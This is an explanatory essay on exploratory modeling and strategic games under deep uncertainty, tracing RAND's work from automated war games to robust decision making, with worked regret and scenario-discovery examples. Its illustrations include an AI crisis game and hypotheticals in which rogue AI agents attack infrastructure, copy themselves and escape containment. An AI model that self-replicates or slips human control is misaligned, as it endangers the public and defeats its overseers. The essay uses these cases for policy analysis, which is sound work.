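# Strategic Games as Exploratory Models: What AI Crisis Exercises Can Show Under Deep Uncertainty

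## Deep uncertainty, exploratory modeling and strategic games

Exploratory modeling is a method of policy analysis in which analysts run a model many times under different assumptions and use the results to reason about a decision, without treating any single run as a forecast. It suits problems where nobody can check the model against what it represents, such as a war that no one has fought. Strategic games, in which people act out a conflict or emergency and make the decisions themselves, are an older tool for many of the same problems. Researchers now use them to study emergencies that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. The two methods share some history at RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California, where analysts began using computer programs as players in the early 1980s, partly because games with people took too long to repeat.

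### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty exists when the people involved in a decision lack knowledge or agreement about how the system behaves, what probabilities to give its possible outcomes, or how good or bad each outcome would be. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* defines it in much the same way. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* joins the three parts with "and/or", so a dispute about any one of them can be enough.

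A car insurer faces ordinary risk. It cannot tell which customers will crash next year, but it can set a premium because long records of claims show roughly how many will and what a crash costs, and everyone in the firm agrees that a claim is a loss. A couple deciding whether to buy a house in a small town where they mean to grow old faces deep uncertainty. They have different models of the town's economy, since she thinks it depends on the factory and he thinks it depends on commuters to the nearby city. Neither can give a reliable probability that the factory will still be open in thirty years. They also value the outcomes differently, as she would give up the garden for a shorter drive to work and he would not.

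In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel distinguish uncertainties that analysts can treat with probabilities from those they cannot. The second group includes doubt about the structure of the model and disagreement among experts about the probabilities themselves. *Deep Uncertainty* quotes the systems analyst Edward Quade, who in 1989 ranked random variation "among the least of our worries" compared with what people do not know about the state of the world and human behavior.

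How sharply deep uncertainty differs from ordinary risk is debatable. In the comments under Kwakkel's article, a reader versed in risk management objected that the parties to almost any decision start out disagreeing, that competent facilitation often brings them to agreement, and that people who can list scenarios usually have some grounds for ranking them. Kwakkel conceded much of this. He replied that many problems mix deeply uncertain factors with others that normal risk analysis can handle, and that a decision about the next few weeks in a stable environment involves much less deep uncertainty than one about infrastructure that will stand for decades. But he maintained that stakeholders with different world views quite typically disagree about how likely a scenario is.

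An AI emergency does not fit neatly into his contrast, because decisions may be needed within days but the environment is far from stable. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on one series of games, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as hypothetical and its definition as contested. One common definition is an AI that performs every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Officials facing such a crisis could lack both an agreed account of how the AI behaves and a record of similar cases from which to estimate frequencies. They could also disagree about how much economic damage to accept to contain the AI. The risk manager's objection still matters, because better technical advice might reduce some of that ignorance.

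### Wargames and AI crisis games

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and then have to deal with the consequences. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) also apply the term to exercises about business competition and disaster response. In their view, a game differs from a novel or film because the players can act on the story and have a responsibility to do so. They therefore distinguish the "presented narrative", which the designers write beforehand, from the "constructed narrative", which the players create through what they say and decide.

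In a tabletop exercise, or seminar game, the players sit together and work through the events mainly by discussion. Perla and McGrady call it a mainstay of military gaming and report its mocking nickname, BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around the Table".

Adjudication is the process of deciding what the players' moves bring about, and it can run by rules or by judgment. Perla and McGrady describe "active control", in which human controllers follow the play and respond to it as it happens, and "passive control", in which the players work against a set of rules fixed in advance, often with a map or a computer to apply them. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes the classic political-military game of the Cold War, in which a Red Team played the Soviet Union and a Blue Team played the United States. A Control Team represented all other countries, reported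 the results of battles, ruled on whether moves were valid, and introduced bad luck, such as the sudden loss of a Blue satellite.

Dark Winter, a two-day game that two American research centers held in June 2001, shows how strongly adjudication can shape a game. Former senior officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed a transmission rate of 1:10, which Perla and McGrady judge to be badly wrong and high enough to make the epidemic virtually unstoppable. The players' desperation was genuine, but it was due in large part to this assumption. Nunn later told Congress that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared.

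An AI crisis game is a wargame or tabletop exercise in which people decide how to respond to an emergency caused by advanced AI. The report by Smith and colleagues is part of RAND's Day After AGI series, whose exercises are fairly typical. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the runs that the report covers (a run is one playing of the game from start to finish), they played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who chaired the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present one.

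A subject-matter expert briefs the group on an unfolding crisis and takes questions. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the crisis is a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The facilitator leads a discussion of aims and options, and the players decide what to recommend to the president. The second turn is set a week later. The expert reports that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide. The players advise the president again, and at the end they review their first response. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts later compare the notes from several runs. The designers write the scenario for both turns in advance, and the report describes no step in which anyone works out what the players' first recommendations achieved, so there is hardly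 any adjudication in the strict sense.

### From automated war games to exploratory modeling

In the late 1970s, American defense analysts had two ways of studying nuclear war, analytic models and war games, and were unhappy with both. The models had explicit assumptions and were easy to rerun with different inputs, but their builders tended to leave out whatever they could not calculate, including leadership, morale and surprise. War games included those factors but were, in Davis and Winnefeld's account, slow, poorly documented and confined to a single scenario. Participants learned in detail how one imagined war had gone but were left unsure how it would have gone under other circumstances.

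A long series of games could do better, though few institutions could run as many as the Naval War College in Newport did before the Pacific campaign of the Second World War. Admiral Chester Nimitz said that hardly anything in that campaign had surprised him, because officers had played it all out beforehand. Davis and Winnefeld note that some of the Newport games came close to the real events and others did not. In their reading, the many games made Nimitz familiar with the problems that geography, the two sides' aims and the limits of their forces would pose.

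In 1979 the Department of Defense asked for a method to combine the strengths of games and models, and in April 1980 RAND started work on one. Its analysts kept the structure of the political-military game but replaced some or all of the human teams with programs. Red Agent and Blue Agent represented the superpowers, Scenario Agent represented other countries, and Force Agent tracked military forces and computed the results of combat. The programs followed explicit rules drawn from expert judgment. Where experts disagreed about how Moscow or Washington would behave, the analysts wrote rival sets of rules and named them Ivan 1, Ivan 2, Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on. They could also give Red Agent mistaken assumptions about Blue and see what the error led to.

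The purpose was what Davis and Winnefeld call multiscenario analysis, which means running the same war repeatedly while changing one or more assumptions. Scenarios, which analysts had previously fed into a study, became its output, and anyone who wanted a run to produce a particular war had to state the assumptions that would lead to it.

Davis and Winnefeld considered making games with human players more systematic instead, but saw four obstacles: such games take a long time, players lose interest after a few repetitions, they dislike working under tight constraints, and a standing staff of experts is expensive. They also admitted that an automated player can be no better than its rules. The programs would do the repeated runs, but human teams could still take any position, and RAND expected to hold ordinary war games as background research for the rules.

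In 1984, Bennett and Davis described a system in which any or all of the players could be programs, in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*. The system became the RAND Strategy Assessment System. Davis, who directed it, later traced RAND's work on uncertainty back to it. In *Exploratory Analysis*, he contrasts planning around one supposedly representative scenario with exploring a "scenario space", whose dimensions include alliances, strategies, weather and the combat equations themselves. He adds that the early system's technology was not yet powerful enough for what he had in mind.

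The term "exploratory modeling" comes from another RAND researcher, Steven Bankes, who was working for the US Army on the value of intelligence and electronic warfare in combat. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) describes a fictional combat simulation that the best experts build with every relevant detail. It grows to several million lines of code, critics find unrealistic results, and nobody can say how sensitive it is to its inputs. Its owners eventually abandon it and start on a successor. Bankes argues that size alone is not the problem, since digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions are also enormous but work very well because their builders can check them by experiment. Policy analysts mostly cannot test their models this way, and they go wrong when they build and interpret them as if they could.

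*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, *Operations Research*, 1993) defined the distinction between consolidative and exploratory modeling. A consolidative model combines established knowledge and, once validated, is used for prediction. Exploratory modeling uses computational experiments to help people reason about highly uncertain systems, and a single run shows only what follows from its assumptions.

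A decade later, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applied this way of using models to choosing what to do. It presented methods for testing near-term strategies against a vast range of plausible futures, with sustainable development as its example. The aim is to find a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably across those futures even if it is best in none of them. The approach became known as robust decision making and is now one of several related methods. In 2017, Kwakkel described a new paradigm of "decision-making under deep uncertainty", which combines exploratory modeling with plans designed from the outset to change as events unfold, and with efforts to help people who disagree work out a decision together. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) collects the field's theory and practice. Kwakkel works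 mainly on climate adaptation and water management, which are very different from the military problems where RAND's version began.

### Bringing the players back

None of this history shows that a game played by people can be an exploratory model. In a footnote on the first page of his 1992 note, Bankes mentions that computer models have other uses, including "gaming systems in support of training", but says he will discuss only models that support analytic studies. He does not rule out using games for analysis, but his argument is about programs that an analyst can inspect, change and run again. RAND's earlier project had turned to programs largely because human players made games hard to repeat in this way.

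Applying his method to AI crisis games is therefore an extension that needs its own argument. Smith and colleagues give a reason to try it when they write that a game can help researchers who do not yet know which factors in a policy problem matter or how those factors relate. They ran their game to learn what the United States should prepare, and their stated aim did not include training. Their reason supports holding games, but it does not settle whether the record of a game is evidence only about the scenario's assumptions and the people who played, or also about the world outside the room. If the record can support conclusions about which strategies hold up and which fail, it also remains to be settled how designers must build, vary and repeat the game before anyone may draw those conclusions.

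## What a run of an unvalidated model can support

It is easier to say what the record of a run can support for computer models than for games, and Bankes did so in 1992. Digital wind tunnels succeed where combat simulations fail because their builders can check them by experiment. Bankes ruled out size as the explanation, and software doesn't explain the difference either, since programmers wrote some of the successful models with tools as primitive as FORTRAN.

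### Why validation fails and detail does not help

Bankes uses "experiment" to mean any comparison of a model's outputs with data from the system it represents. The data can be historical, in which case the analyst sets the inputs to match a past situation and checks whether the model reproduces what happened. Most policy problems present some obstacle to such experiments. Combat modelers, for example, cannot settle a disagreement by staging World War III several times. In other cases, the historical record is too thin, the theory is too immature to yield predictions, or the analyst has to guess the starting conditions. Many models are also nonlinear, meaning that their outputs do not change in proportion to their inputs, so modest uncertainty about the inputs can produce very large uncertainty about the result.

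Analysts often fall back on partial checks, such as testing one component against data or asking whether the overall pattern looks right. In *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models*, Richardson gives the example of a generic city model whose individual numbers are invented. He argues that readers will accept the invented numbers as long as the ratio of workers to jobs stays near one. Richardson claims only that such checks can build confidence in a model, not that they validate it. Bankes is more wary, saying that partial checks narrow the uncertainty but leave the model unable to make detailed predictions. He thinks the word "validity" obscures this because people use it both for a yes-or-no property and for a matter of degree.

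Oreskes (1994), in *Verification Validation and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, goes further than Bankes and argues that nobody can demonstrate the truth of a proposition except in a closed system. She imagines telling someone that she will stay home and revise her paper if it rains. It rains and she is out, but her statement was still a true account of what she intended. By that standard, even the wind tunnel is unverified. Bankes's argument requires only the weaker claim that some models predict reliably and most policy models do not.

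Adding detail makes a model look more realistic without testing it. Scientists prefer the simplest of several models that predict correctly, but when no model can predict, people tend to judge each one by how much it includes, as if every added factor brought it closer to the truth. Bankes calls this false reductionism. Each new factor also brings inputs that someone has to estimate. Trying every combination of ten uncertain inputs, with just two values each, takes 1,024 runs, and thirty inputs take more than a billion. Bankes recommends starting from the question, building the smallest model that can address it, and adding detail only where the answer turns out to depend on it.

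### A run as an experiment on the model

The distinction between consolidative and exploratory modeling follows from this. A validated consolidative model can stand in for the real system, so one run can answer a question about that system, perhaps with a margin of error. In exploratory modeling, each set of assumptions gets its own answer, and the analyst works "without privileging any one set" (Lempert, 2015). *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* presents these as two ways of using models, so the same program can be used either way. A general who reads the best-estimate run of a combat simulation as a forecast is using the simulation as a consolidative model without the validation needed to justify that.

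In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes describes a carmaker that had to choose among six product programs, with a billion dollars at stake. A chart of returns under the standard assumptions showed Program 2 as the best. But the chart was in effect a forecast for the next 7 to 12 years, and it depended on guesses about consumer taste, exchange rates and the price of oil. It did not persuade managers who expected a different future. Bankes and his colleagues then combined models from the company's technical groups and ran them over wide ranges of assumptions. No program was best under all of them. People from different departments began pointing to regions of the new charts and arguing about whether the conditions there were worth serious concern.

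For Bankes, a run of an unvalidated model is an experiment on the model itself. It shows that if we assume X, then Y follows. This can be worth knowing even when X is doubtful, since people rarely foresee everything their assumptions imply, and even quite simple models surprise their builders. Jay Forrester, who founded the simulation field of system dynamics, had made a similar case decades earlier. In a passage that Richardson quotes, he argued that a precise statement with assumed numbers shows "the kinds of things which can happen", and that modelers can improve its accuracy later if those things prove important.

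Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's outputs change with its inputs, matters much more if a run is only a conditional statement. For a predictive model, it is a side task used to estimate how large an error to expect. Many teams run a few variations on a complex simulation and call that a sensitivity analysis, which Bankes finds "rather suspect". Testing the extreme values of each input may be enough when outputs vary smoothly, but a nonlinear model's output can jump between those extremes.

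Bankes writes that sensitivity analysis is the main result of exploratory modeling. The analyst studies how outcomes vary across assumptions, including rival models with different structures, and gets an imperfect picture that improves gradually with more runs. *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, a later paper on exploratory modeling, asks under what circumstances a policy would do well or fail. Scenario discovery, a technique from robust decision making, automates part of the search for those circumstances.

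Even a thorough set of runs does not establish a policy conclusion on its own. In Bankes's view, a study produces an argument that reasons from assumptions to a conclusion. Model runs may supply some of the steps, and the finished argument may not mention a model at all. He compares the computer to a blackboard, which people use to work through reasoning too long to hold in their heads, though nobody believes an argument because it was written on one.

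Suppose that in some simulation, rogue AI agents that double in number every day escape containment if officials wait a week before disconnecting networks. The run establishes only that conditional. Computer scientists would have to judge whether real agents could copy themselves that fast, and engineers whether anyone could disconnect the networks. More runs of the same simulation cannot answer either question. This is what Bankes means when he writes that analysts must establish the relevance of an insight outside the model.

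### Forms of argument

Bankes lists several ways runs can support an argument. He does not say how many runs each one requires, but that can mostly be inferred from its logic.

A single run can refute the claim that something cannot happen. If an adviser insists that disconnecting networks always contains rogue agents, one run of a plausible model in which it fails is enough to refute the "always". By Richardson's account, Forrester reasoned similarly in *Urban Dynamics* (1969) when he left the suburbs out of his model of a city. If the model produced urban decay anyway, then decay did not require suburbs, though suburbs could still have contributed to the decline of actual cities. An opponent can defeat such an argument by showing that the result came from a programming error or an assumption that nobody should accept. An opponent can also make the weaker claim that the outcome is unlikely,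 and one run is no evidence against that.

Worst cases help people who care most about avoiding disaster to choose between options. One run is enough to show that an option can go at least this badly. But choosing on that basis requires knowing the worst outcome of each option, which depends on all the runs that nobody has tried. Analysts therefore have to search extensively, and a worse case found later can reverse the choice. If a case is so severe that every response fails, as almost any would have against the epidemic in Dark Winter, it gives no reason to prefer one response to another. Analysts can avoid this problem by using regret, which compares each strategy with the best one available in the same future.

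An a fortiori argument uses a model that is wrong in a known direction. If an option fails even in a model that favors it, it should also fail in reality. One comparison can be enough, because the argument depends on knowing the direction of the error, not on the number of runs. The argument doesn't hold if the model is less favorable than reality, or if harsher conditions would improve the option's results.

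Showing that a conclusion holds in every plausible model is much harder. Bankes presents exploratory modeling as a search for such conclusions, since people can safely draw them despite what they do not know. There are generally infinitely many plausible models, so the claim always rests on a sample, which is why Bankes later called such reasoning inductive. A single counterexample defeats the claim, and so does leaving out a plausible model, so choosing the plausible models is a problem in its own right.

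Analysts can also use runs to find conditions under which rival models give different results. This takes at least two runs, one of each model under the same conditions. For example, the agents in an AI cyberattack might spread through stolen passwords in one model and through software flaws in another. Both models might reproduce the first day of the attack and then diverge once everyone has changed their passwords. Officials can learn from the runs what to watch for, but only an observation can decide between the models. The approach fails if nobody can make that observation, or if modelers can adjust the losing model afterward until it fits. Analysts can pair runs in the same way to find the conditions in which extra spending makes a difference.

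One run can therefore disprove a universal claim about a model, but a small number of runs cannot prove one. If a strategy fails in 5 percent of the combinations of assumptions that analysts consider plausible, ten runs chosen at random will contain no failures about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A hundred runs will almost always include at least one. But if the strategy fails in only one combination in a thousand, a hundred random runs will usually include no failures. These failure rates are shares of the combinations of assumptions, not the probability that the strategy will fail in the world.

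Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so Bankes and his colleagues also used methods that search directly for counterexamples, along with controls that let a user look for them by hand. A search that finds no failures still supports only the limited claim that a policy performs well "in all of the futures tested", the wording used in Uncertain Futures' online guide *exploratory modelling*.

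### Six uses for a bad model

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, approached the problem through what his colleagues at RAND and others actually did with models they could not validate. A bad model, in his sense, is one that seems realistic enough to the analyst but either conflicts with data or has no data for or against it. Most military combat models qualify. Hodges says that he intends the term to be polemical, but he also thinks that people can use bad models legitimately in six ways:

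1. as a bookkeeping device that condenses masses of data, or gives people a reason to record data carefully;
2. as part of an automatic management system;
3. as a vehicle for a fortiori arguments;
4. as an aid to thinking, for instance by suggesting hypotheses;
5. as an illustration that helps to sell an idea, like an architect's scale model;
6. as a training aid.

Each use has its own standard of success, and agreement with reality is often irrelevant. DRIVE, a RAND program that scheduled repairs for the US Air Force, assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of records show. Early results from a depot in Ogden still suggested that it scheduled repairs as advertised, which is what matters for a management system. Some railroad simulators are unrealistic on purpose. At certain simulated speeds, telegraph poles passing the side windows can seem to flicker and distract trainees,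 so the designers replaced them with a zebra pattern.

A feature that helps training can make a model less useful for analysis. At the National Training Center, US Army brigades practice in the desert against an extremely skilled resident force that knows the terrain. The trainers want mistakes to have serious consequences. But when a visiting brigade loses, an analyst cannot easily tell whether the cause was its doctrine or the resident force's unrealistic advantage.

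The a fortiori argument is the use that draws a conclusion about the world from a model known to be false. Hodges illustrates it with JANUS, a combat simulation that a colleague used in research on new weapons for the Army. The colleague defended JANUS by saying that it "limits the bullshit" of people promoting new technologies. In JANUS, an exotic weapon works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident, so the simulation is biased in the weapon's favor.

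Suppose that the weapon does badly in JANUS anyway. To argue from this that the Army should not buy it, an analyst has to defend three claims:

- Under the conditions in JANUS, rejecting the weapon is the better policy. The analyst has to derive this correctly from the model, but JANUS need not be realistic, since the argument presumes that it is not.
- JANUS marks a boundary on the real situation, in that actual combat would be at least as hard on the weapon. This is a claim about the world, and it needs evidence from outside the simulation.
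- The ways in which real combat differs from JANUS count further against the weapon. An analyst may be tempted to check this by making conditions harsher inside JANUS. Hodges accepts that only if the values of the inputs are all that is wrong with the model. Otherwise the support has to come from common sense about the world, which he calls acceptable "although not squeaky clean".

The argument works in only one direction. Let *h* be the harshness of the conditions and *v(h)* the weapon's performance under them. JANUS has mild conditions, *h₀*, and real combat has some *h* ≥ *h₀*. If performance never improves as conditions get harsher, then *v(h)* ≤ *v(h₀)*. A weapon that falls short of the required standard in JANUS therefore falls short in combat too. A weapon that meets the standard in JANUS will do no better in combat and might do far worse. JANUS can therefore justify rejecting an exotic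 weapon but not buying one. When the alternative is an older weapon, the analyst needs a further premise, because harsh conditions might reduce the older weapon's performance even more.

The assumption that harsher conditions never help can fail. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, used a simple combat model to show that giving one side more capability can make the battle turn out worse for that side. These reversals arise when commanders decide on reinforcements according to the state of the battle. For example, a stronger Blue attack might cause Red to commit its reserves earlier. The reversals can be widespread, and Dewar and his colleagues relate them to mathematical chaos.

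A later version of the study, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), explains that even modelers who claim only to know which of two weapons is better, not to predict exact outcomes, need a model in which more combat power never leads to a worse outcome. The model cannot show whether such reversals occur in real combat. If they do, common sense about harsher conditions is weak support for rejecting the weapon.

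### Insight into the assumptions or into the world

Defenders of unvalidated models often say that they provide insight. Hodges took "insight" in its dictionary sense, the power of seeing into a situation, and objected that a bad model lets its user see only into the model's own assertions. Most surprising results turn out to be errors in the data or the code, or artifacts of using a specific number to represent a vague belief. The user learns only about the model's assumptions from the few that survive inspection, which Hodges calls "arithmetic, not science". The model has provided insight only if the surprise leads the user to go and learn something about the world.

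Hodges illustrates the point by imagining a research team that pays his 15-year-old nephew to fill in the missing numbers on its briefing charts. The researchers would then look for a plausible explanation of each set of numbers and discard any set they couldn't explain. Hodges argues that the remaining charts would have the same logical standing as the output of a combat model and cost much less. A modeler could reply that a model's numbers follow from substantive assumptions. Hodges answers that combat modelers change a model whenever its output looks unreasonable, so its results have passed much the same filter as the nephew's. This also weakens Richardson's guideline that confidence should grow with the number of runs that show realistic behavior, because those runs are poor evidence if the builders adjusted the model until it behaved realistically.

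Bankes accepts that a run reveals only what follows from the model's assumptions, but he puts a higher value on knowing what follows. Officials must decide despite the uncertainty, even if they decide to do nothing, and they will act on their assumptions whether or not anyone has worked out what those assumptions imply. If a harmless-looking assumption turns out to lead to disaster, anyone who holds it has reason to reexamine it. He also cites chaos theory, in which researchers first saw strange behavior in computer simulations, then studied it in physical systems and mathematics.

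Hodges's comparison is persuasive for a number quoted by itself in a briefing. It is less persuasive for a step in an argument, because a critic can trace a readable model's results to its assumptions and dispute them, while the nephew's figures follow from nothing. Hodges himself also allows that JANUS can support rejecting a weapon, which the nephew's charts could not do. But JANUS can do this only with a premise about real combat, and the conclusion can be no stronger than the evidence for that premise.

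One RAND program manager told Hodges that his team had followed a rule of this kind with TAC-SAGE, another combat model, reporting only conclusions it could justify independently of the model. The manager also saw little harm in presenting a well-founded number as a model's output if a client would not accept it otherwise. Hodges disagreed, because this concealed where the number had come from.

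## How robust decision making tests a strategy

To choose which runs to make, analysts using robust decision making start from a strategy that somebody is considering. Lempert (2016) describes this as doing the analysis "backwards" in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, a talk on climate research. Analysts look for futures in which the strategy misses its goals, then use those futures to design a better one.

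In conventional decision analysis, the parties first agree on how likely each future is. They then multiply an option's value in each future by that future's probability, add the results to get the option's expected value, and choose the option with the highest expected value. If they can't agree on the probabilities, they cannot compare the options this way. Lempert recounts that someone at a public meeting asked a planning director at the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California whether he trusted the climate models his agency was using. The director replied that he did not necessarily trust the models, but he did trust the agency's contingency plans.

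### The steps in one early study

RAND lists five steps in robust decision making: framing the decision, evaluating a strategy across futures, analyzing its vulnerabilities, comparing trade-offs, and adding new futures and strategies. Analysts usually repeat the cycle, and often revise a strategy before they compare it with others.

Lempert's *A new decision sciences for complex systems* (2002) argues that models of complex systems contain a lot of useful information, but often not the kind that conventional decision analysis requires. His example, from work with David Robalino, is whether governments that want to cut greenhouse gas emissions should subsidize clean technology as well as tax carbon.

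To frame a decision, the parties and the analysts write down four things, which the field abbreviates as XLRM:

- the uncertainties outside the decision makers' control (X);
- the policy levers, meaning the actions that make up the strategies (L);
- the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results (R);
- the measures of success (M).

Robalino and Lempert's analysis had thirty uncertain inputs, including the future cost of clean technology, how quickly its users learn from one another, and the damage from climate change. They compared four strategies: a carbon tax, a subsidy, both together, and neither. They modeled the relationships with a simulation in which many producers choose among energy sources with high, medium or low emissions. Their main measure of success was the present value of world economic output.

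Next, they ran each strategy in many futures. They accepted a future only if the simulation reproduced the growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000, and they searched for the most varied set that met this and a few other requirements. This left 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to tenfold. Testing four strategies in each takes 6,444 runs. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two, so the researchers concentrated on those.

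They then looked for the conditions under which each strategy did badly. The tax alone did best when new technology could spread fairly easily and climate damage was low. The tax and subsidy together did best in the other futures. This combination can be seen as a revision of the tax, since the subsidy helps in futures where producers would otherwise adopt clean technology too slowly.

Leaving the subsidy out when the combination was better worsened the outcome much more than adding it when the tax alone was better. Robalino and Lempert therefore suggested that the combination might be the more robust choice. They had examined only six of the thirty inputs closely, so they used an algorithm to search the others for a future that would contradict this suggestion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counterexample.

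A study like this can recommend only strategies that someone thought to test. Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty*, warn that analysts who test only a limited set of options can miss important trade-offs, especially when a decision has many parts and conflicting objectives. Many newer studies therefore use optimization algorithms to propose additional strategies.

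### Regret and satisficing in an invented example

Suppose a cyberattack has destroyed infrastructure, and officials do not know whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI launched it. They are considering three strategies: confronting China, cooperating with China against a common threat, or hardening and isolating their own computer systems. The values in this table are invented and run from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

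| Strategy | Value if China did it | Value if terrorists did it | Value if a rogue AI did it | Maximum regret | Futures passed at 50 | Futures passed at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 80 | 20 | 5 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate with China | 10 | 70 | 75 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Harden and isolate systems | 60 | 60 | 55 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

Regret is the best value attainable in a future minus the strategy's value there. If *v(s, f)* is the value of strategy *s* in future *f*, then

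regret*(s, f)* = max *v(·, f)* − *v(s, f)*,

where the maximum runs over all the strategies tested. If China launched the attack, the best attainable value is 80, from confrontation. Cooperation is worth only 10 there, so its regret is 70, and hardening has a regret of 20. If terrorists did it, the regrets are 50 for confrontation, 0 for cooperation and 10 for hardening. If a rogue AI did it, they are 70, 0 and 20.

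Officials who want to minimize their maximum regret would choose hardening, whose maximum is 20. But hardening is not the best strategy in any of the three futures, so it has some regret whoever the attacker is.

Satisficing measures a strategy by the share of futures in which its value clears a threshold. At a threshold of 50, hardening passes in all three futures, cooperation in two and confrontation in one. At 65, cooperation still passes in two and confrontation in one, but hardening passes in none, because its value never exceeds 60. Raising the threshold alone reverses the ranking of hardening and cooperation.

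The right threshold depends on what the values represent. If any result below 65 means hospitals lose power for longer than their generators can run, hardening fails whoever the attacker is, and its small regret does not make up for that. If 50 is enough to keep the hospitals open, hardening is the only strategy that always does so.

Satisficing requires officials to know only whether each result is good enough, but regret requires them to compare the sizes of losses, so that losing 20 points to China means the same as losing 20 points to a rogue AI. A computer model calculates such values from its assumptions, whereas a game with human players may supply only some of them.

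### Probability thresholds

People who disagree about probabilities can still use the table. Suppose that investigators rule out terrorists, and let *p* be the probability that China launched the attack. A rogue AI then has probability 1 − *p*, and the expected values are:

- confront China: 80*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 75*p*
- cooperate with China: 10*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 75 − 65*p*
- harden and isolate systems: 60*p* + 55(1 − *p*) = 55 + 5*p*

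Hardening has a higher expected value than cooperation when 55 + 5*p* is greater than 75 − 65*p*, or when *p* is above 2/7 (about 29 percent). It has a higher expected value than confrontation when 55 + 5*p* is greater than 5 + 75*p*, or when *p* is below 5/7 (about 71 percent). Hardening therefore has the highest expected value when *p* is between 2/7 and 5/7.

Suppose one official thinks there is a 35 percent chance that China was responsible for the attack, and a colleague thinks the chance is 65 percent. If both accept the values in the table, both should choose hardening, so they don't need to agree on the probability for now. A third official who puts it at 80 percent should prefer confrontation. The three could then discuss whether the evidence justifies a probability above 71 percent, which is a narrower question than what the exact probability is.

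The thresholds depend on the values as much as on the strategies. If hardening were worth 45 against a rogue AI instead of 55, it would be the best choice only for probabilities between 3/8 and 2/3. Officials who disagree about the values may therefore need several versions of the calculation.

Robalino and Lempert did something similar when they charted the probability of high climate damage against the probability of serious obstacles to new technology. A line separated the beliefs that favored the tax alone from those that favored the combination, and the latter covered the larger area. Readers could find their own beliefs on the chart and see which policy those beliefs supported.

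### Finding the conditions for failure

Anyone can find the failures among three futures by looking at the table, but for thousands of runs analysts use scenario discovery, which searches for the few conditions that best describe where a strategy fails. They mark every run as a success or a failure, and an algorithm looks for a region of the inputs that contains many failures. In a model of an AI emergency, the region might be the runs in which the AI copies itself more than twice a day and officials wait more than three days to disconnect networks.

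Analysts judge such a description partly by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the region. Density is the share of runs inside the region that fail. Suppose a strategy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a described region holds 160 runs, of which 120 fail. The region's coverage is 120/200, or 60 percent, and its density is 120/160, or 75 percent.

The region is useful because failures are more common there than across all runs, where the rate is 20 percent. But the 840 runs outside it still include 80 failures, so avoiding those conditions does not make the strategy safe. The density, like any failure rate across runs, is not the probability that the strategy will fail in the real world.

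Widening the region usually raises coverage and lowers density. A larger region with 400 runs and 180 failures would have 90 percent coverage but only 45 percent density. Analysts also want a region people can understand, which generally means one defined by few conditions. *Scenario discovery*, a set of course slides, notes that the three aims often compete and describes interpretability as "highly subjective".

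The Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, is a widely used algorithm. It starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the density of failures among the runs that remain. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to software for exploratory modeling, applies PRIM to data from a study by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert. The study tested a proposed US renewable energy target in 882 runs, and the cases of interest were the 89 most expensive. The first box held 45 runs, all among those 89, so its density was 100 percent and its coverage about 51 percent. But describing that box takes limits on six inputs, which is a lot for an official to keep in mind.

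Bryant and Lempert used four inputs to define one of their published scenarios and, in an extract that Lempert reproduces, checked whether each one belonged there. The production cost of biofuel had the weakest support. It turned up in 90 percent of the searches they repeated on smaller samples of the data, while inputs outside the scenario turned up in 40 percent or less, but a standard significance test would have rejected it. So even with a fixed set of runs, analysts have to use judgment in describing where a strategy fails.

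### The Colorado River

The Colorado River provides water to nearly 40 million people, and the US government needs rules for operating the river's reservoirs after 2026. Hydrologists expect the river to carry less water in future, but they do not know how much less and do not agree on the probabilities. The Bureau of Reclamation manages the river's large federal dams. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency used decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) in its draft environmental impact statement.

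The agency ran each proposed set of rules through 1,200 futures covering 2027 to 2060. Each future combined one of 400 possible river-flow sequences with one of three starting reservoir levels. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how its staff chose the sequences. They took 200 from three collections, based on recent flows, climate projections and a long-term drying trend. An algorithm then selected 200 more from two larger collections, each time choosing the sequence least like those already in the set. The staff had first removed 996 very wet sequences because they doubted such high flows were realistic.

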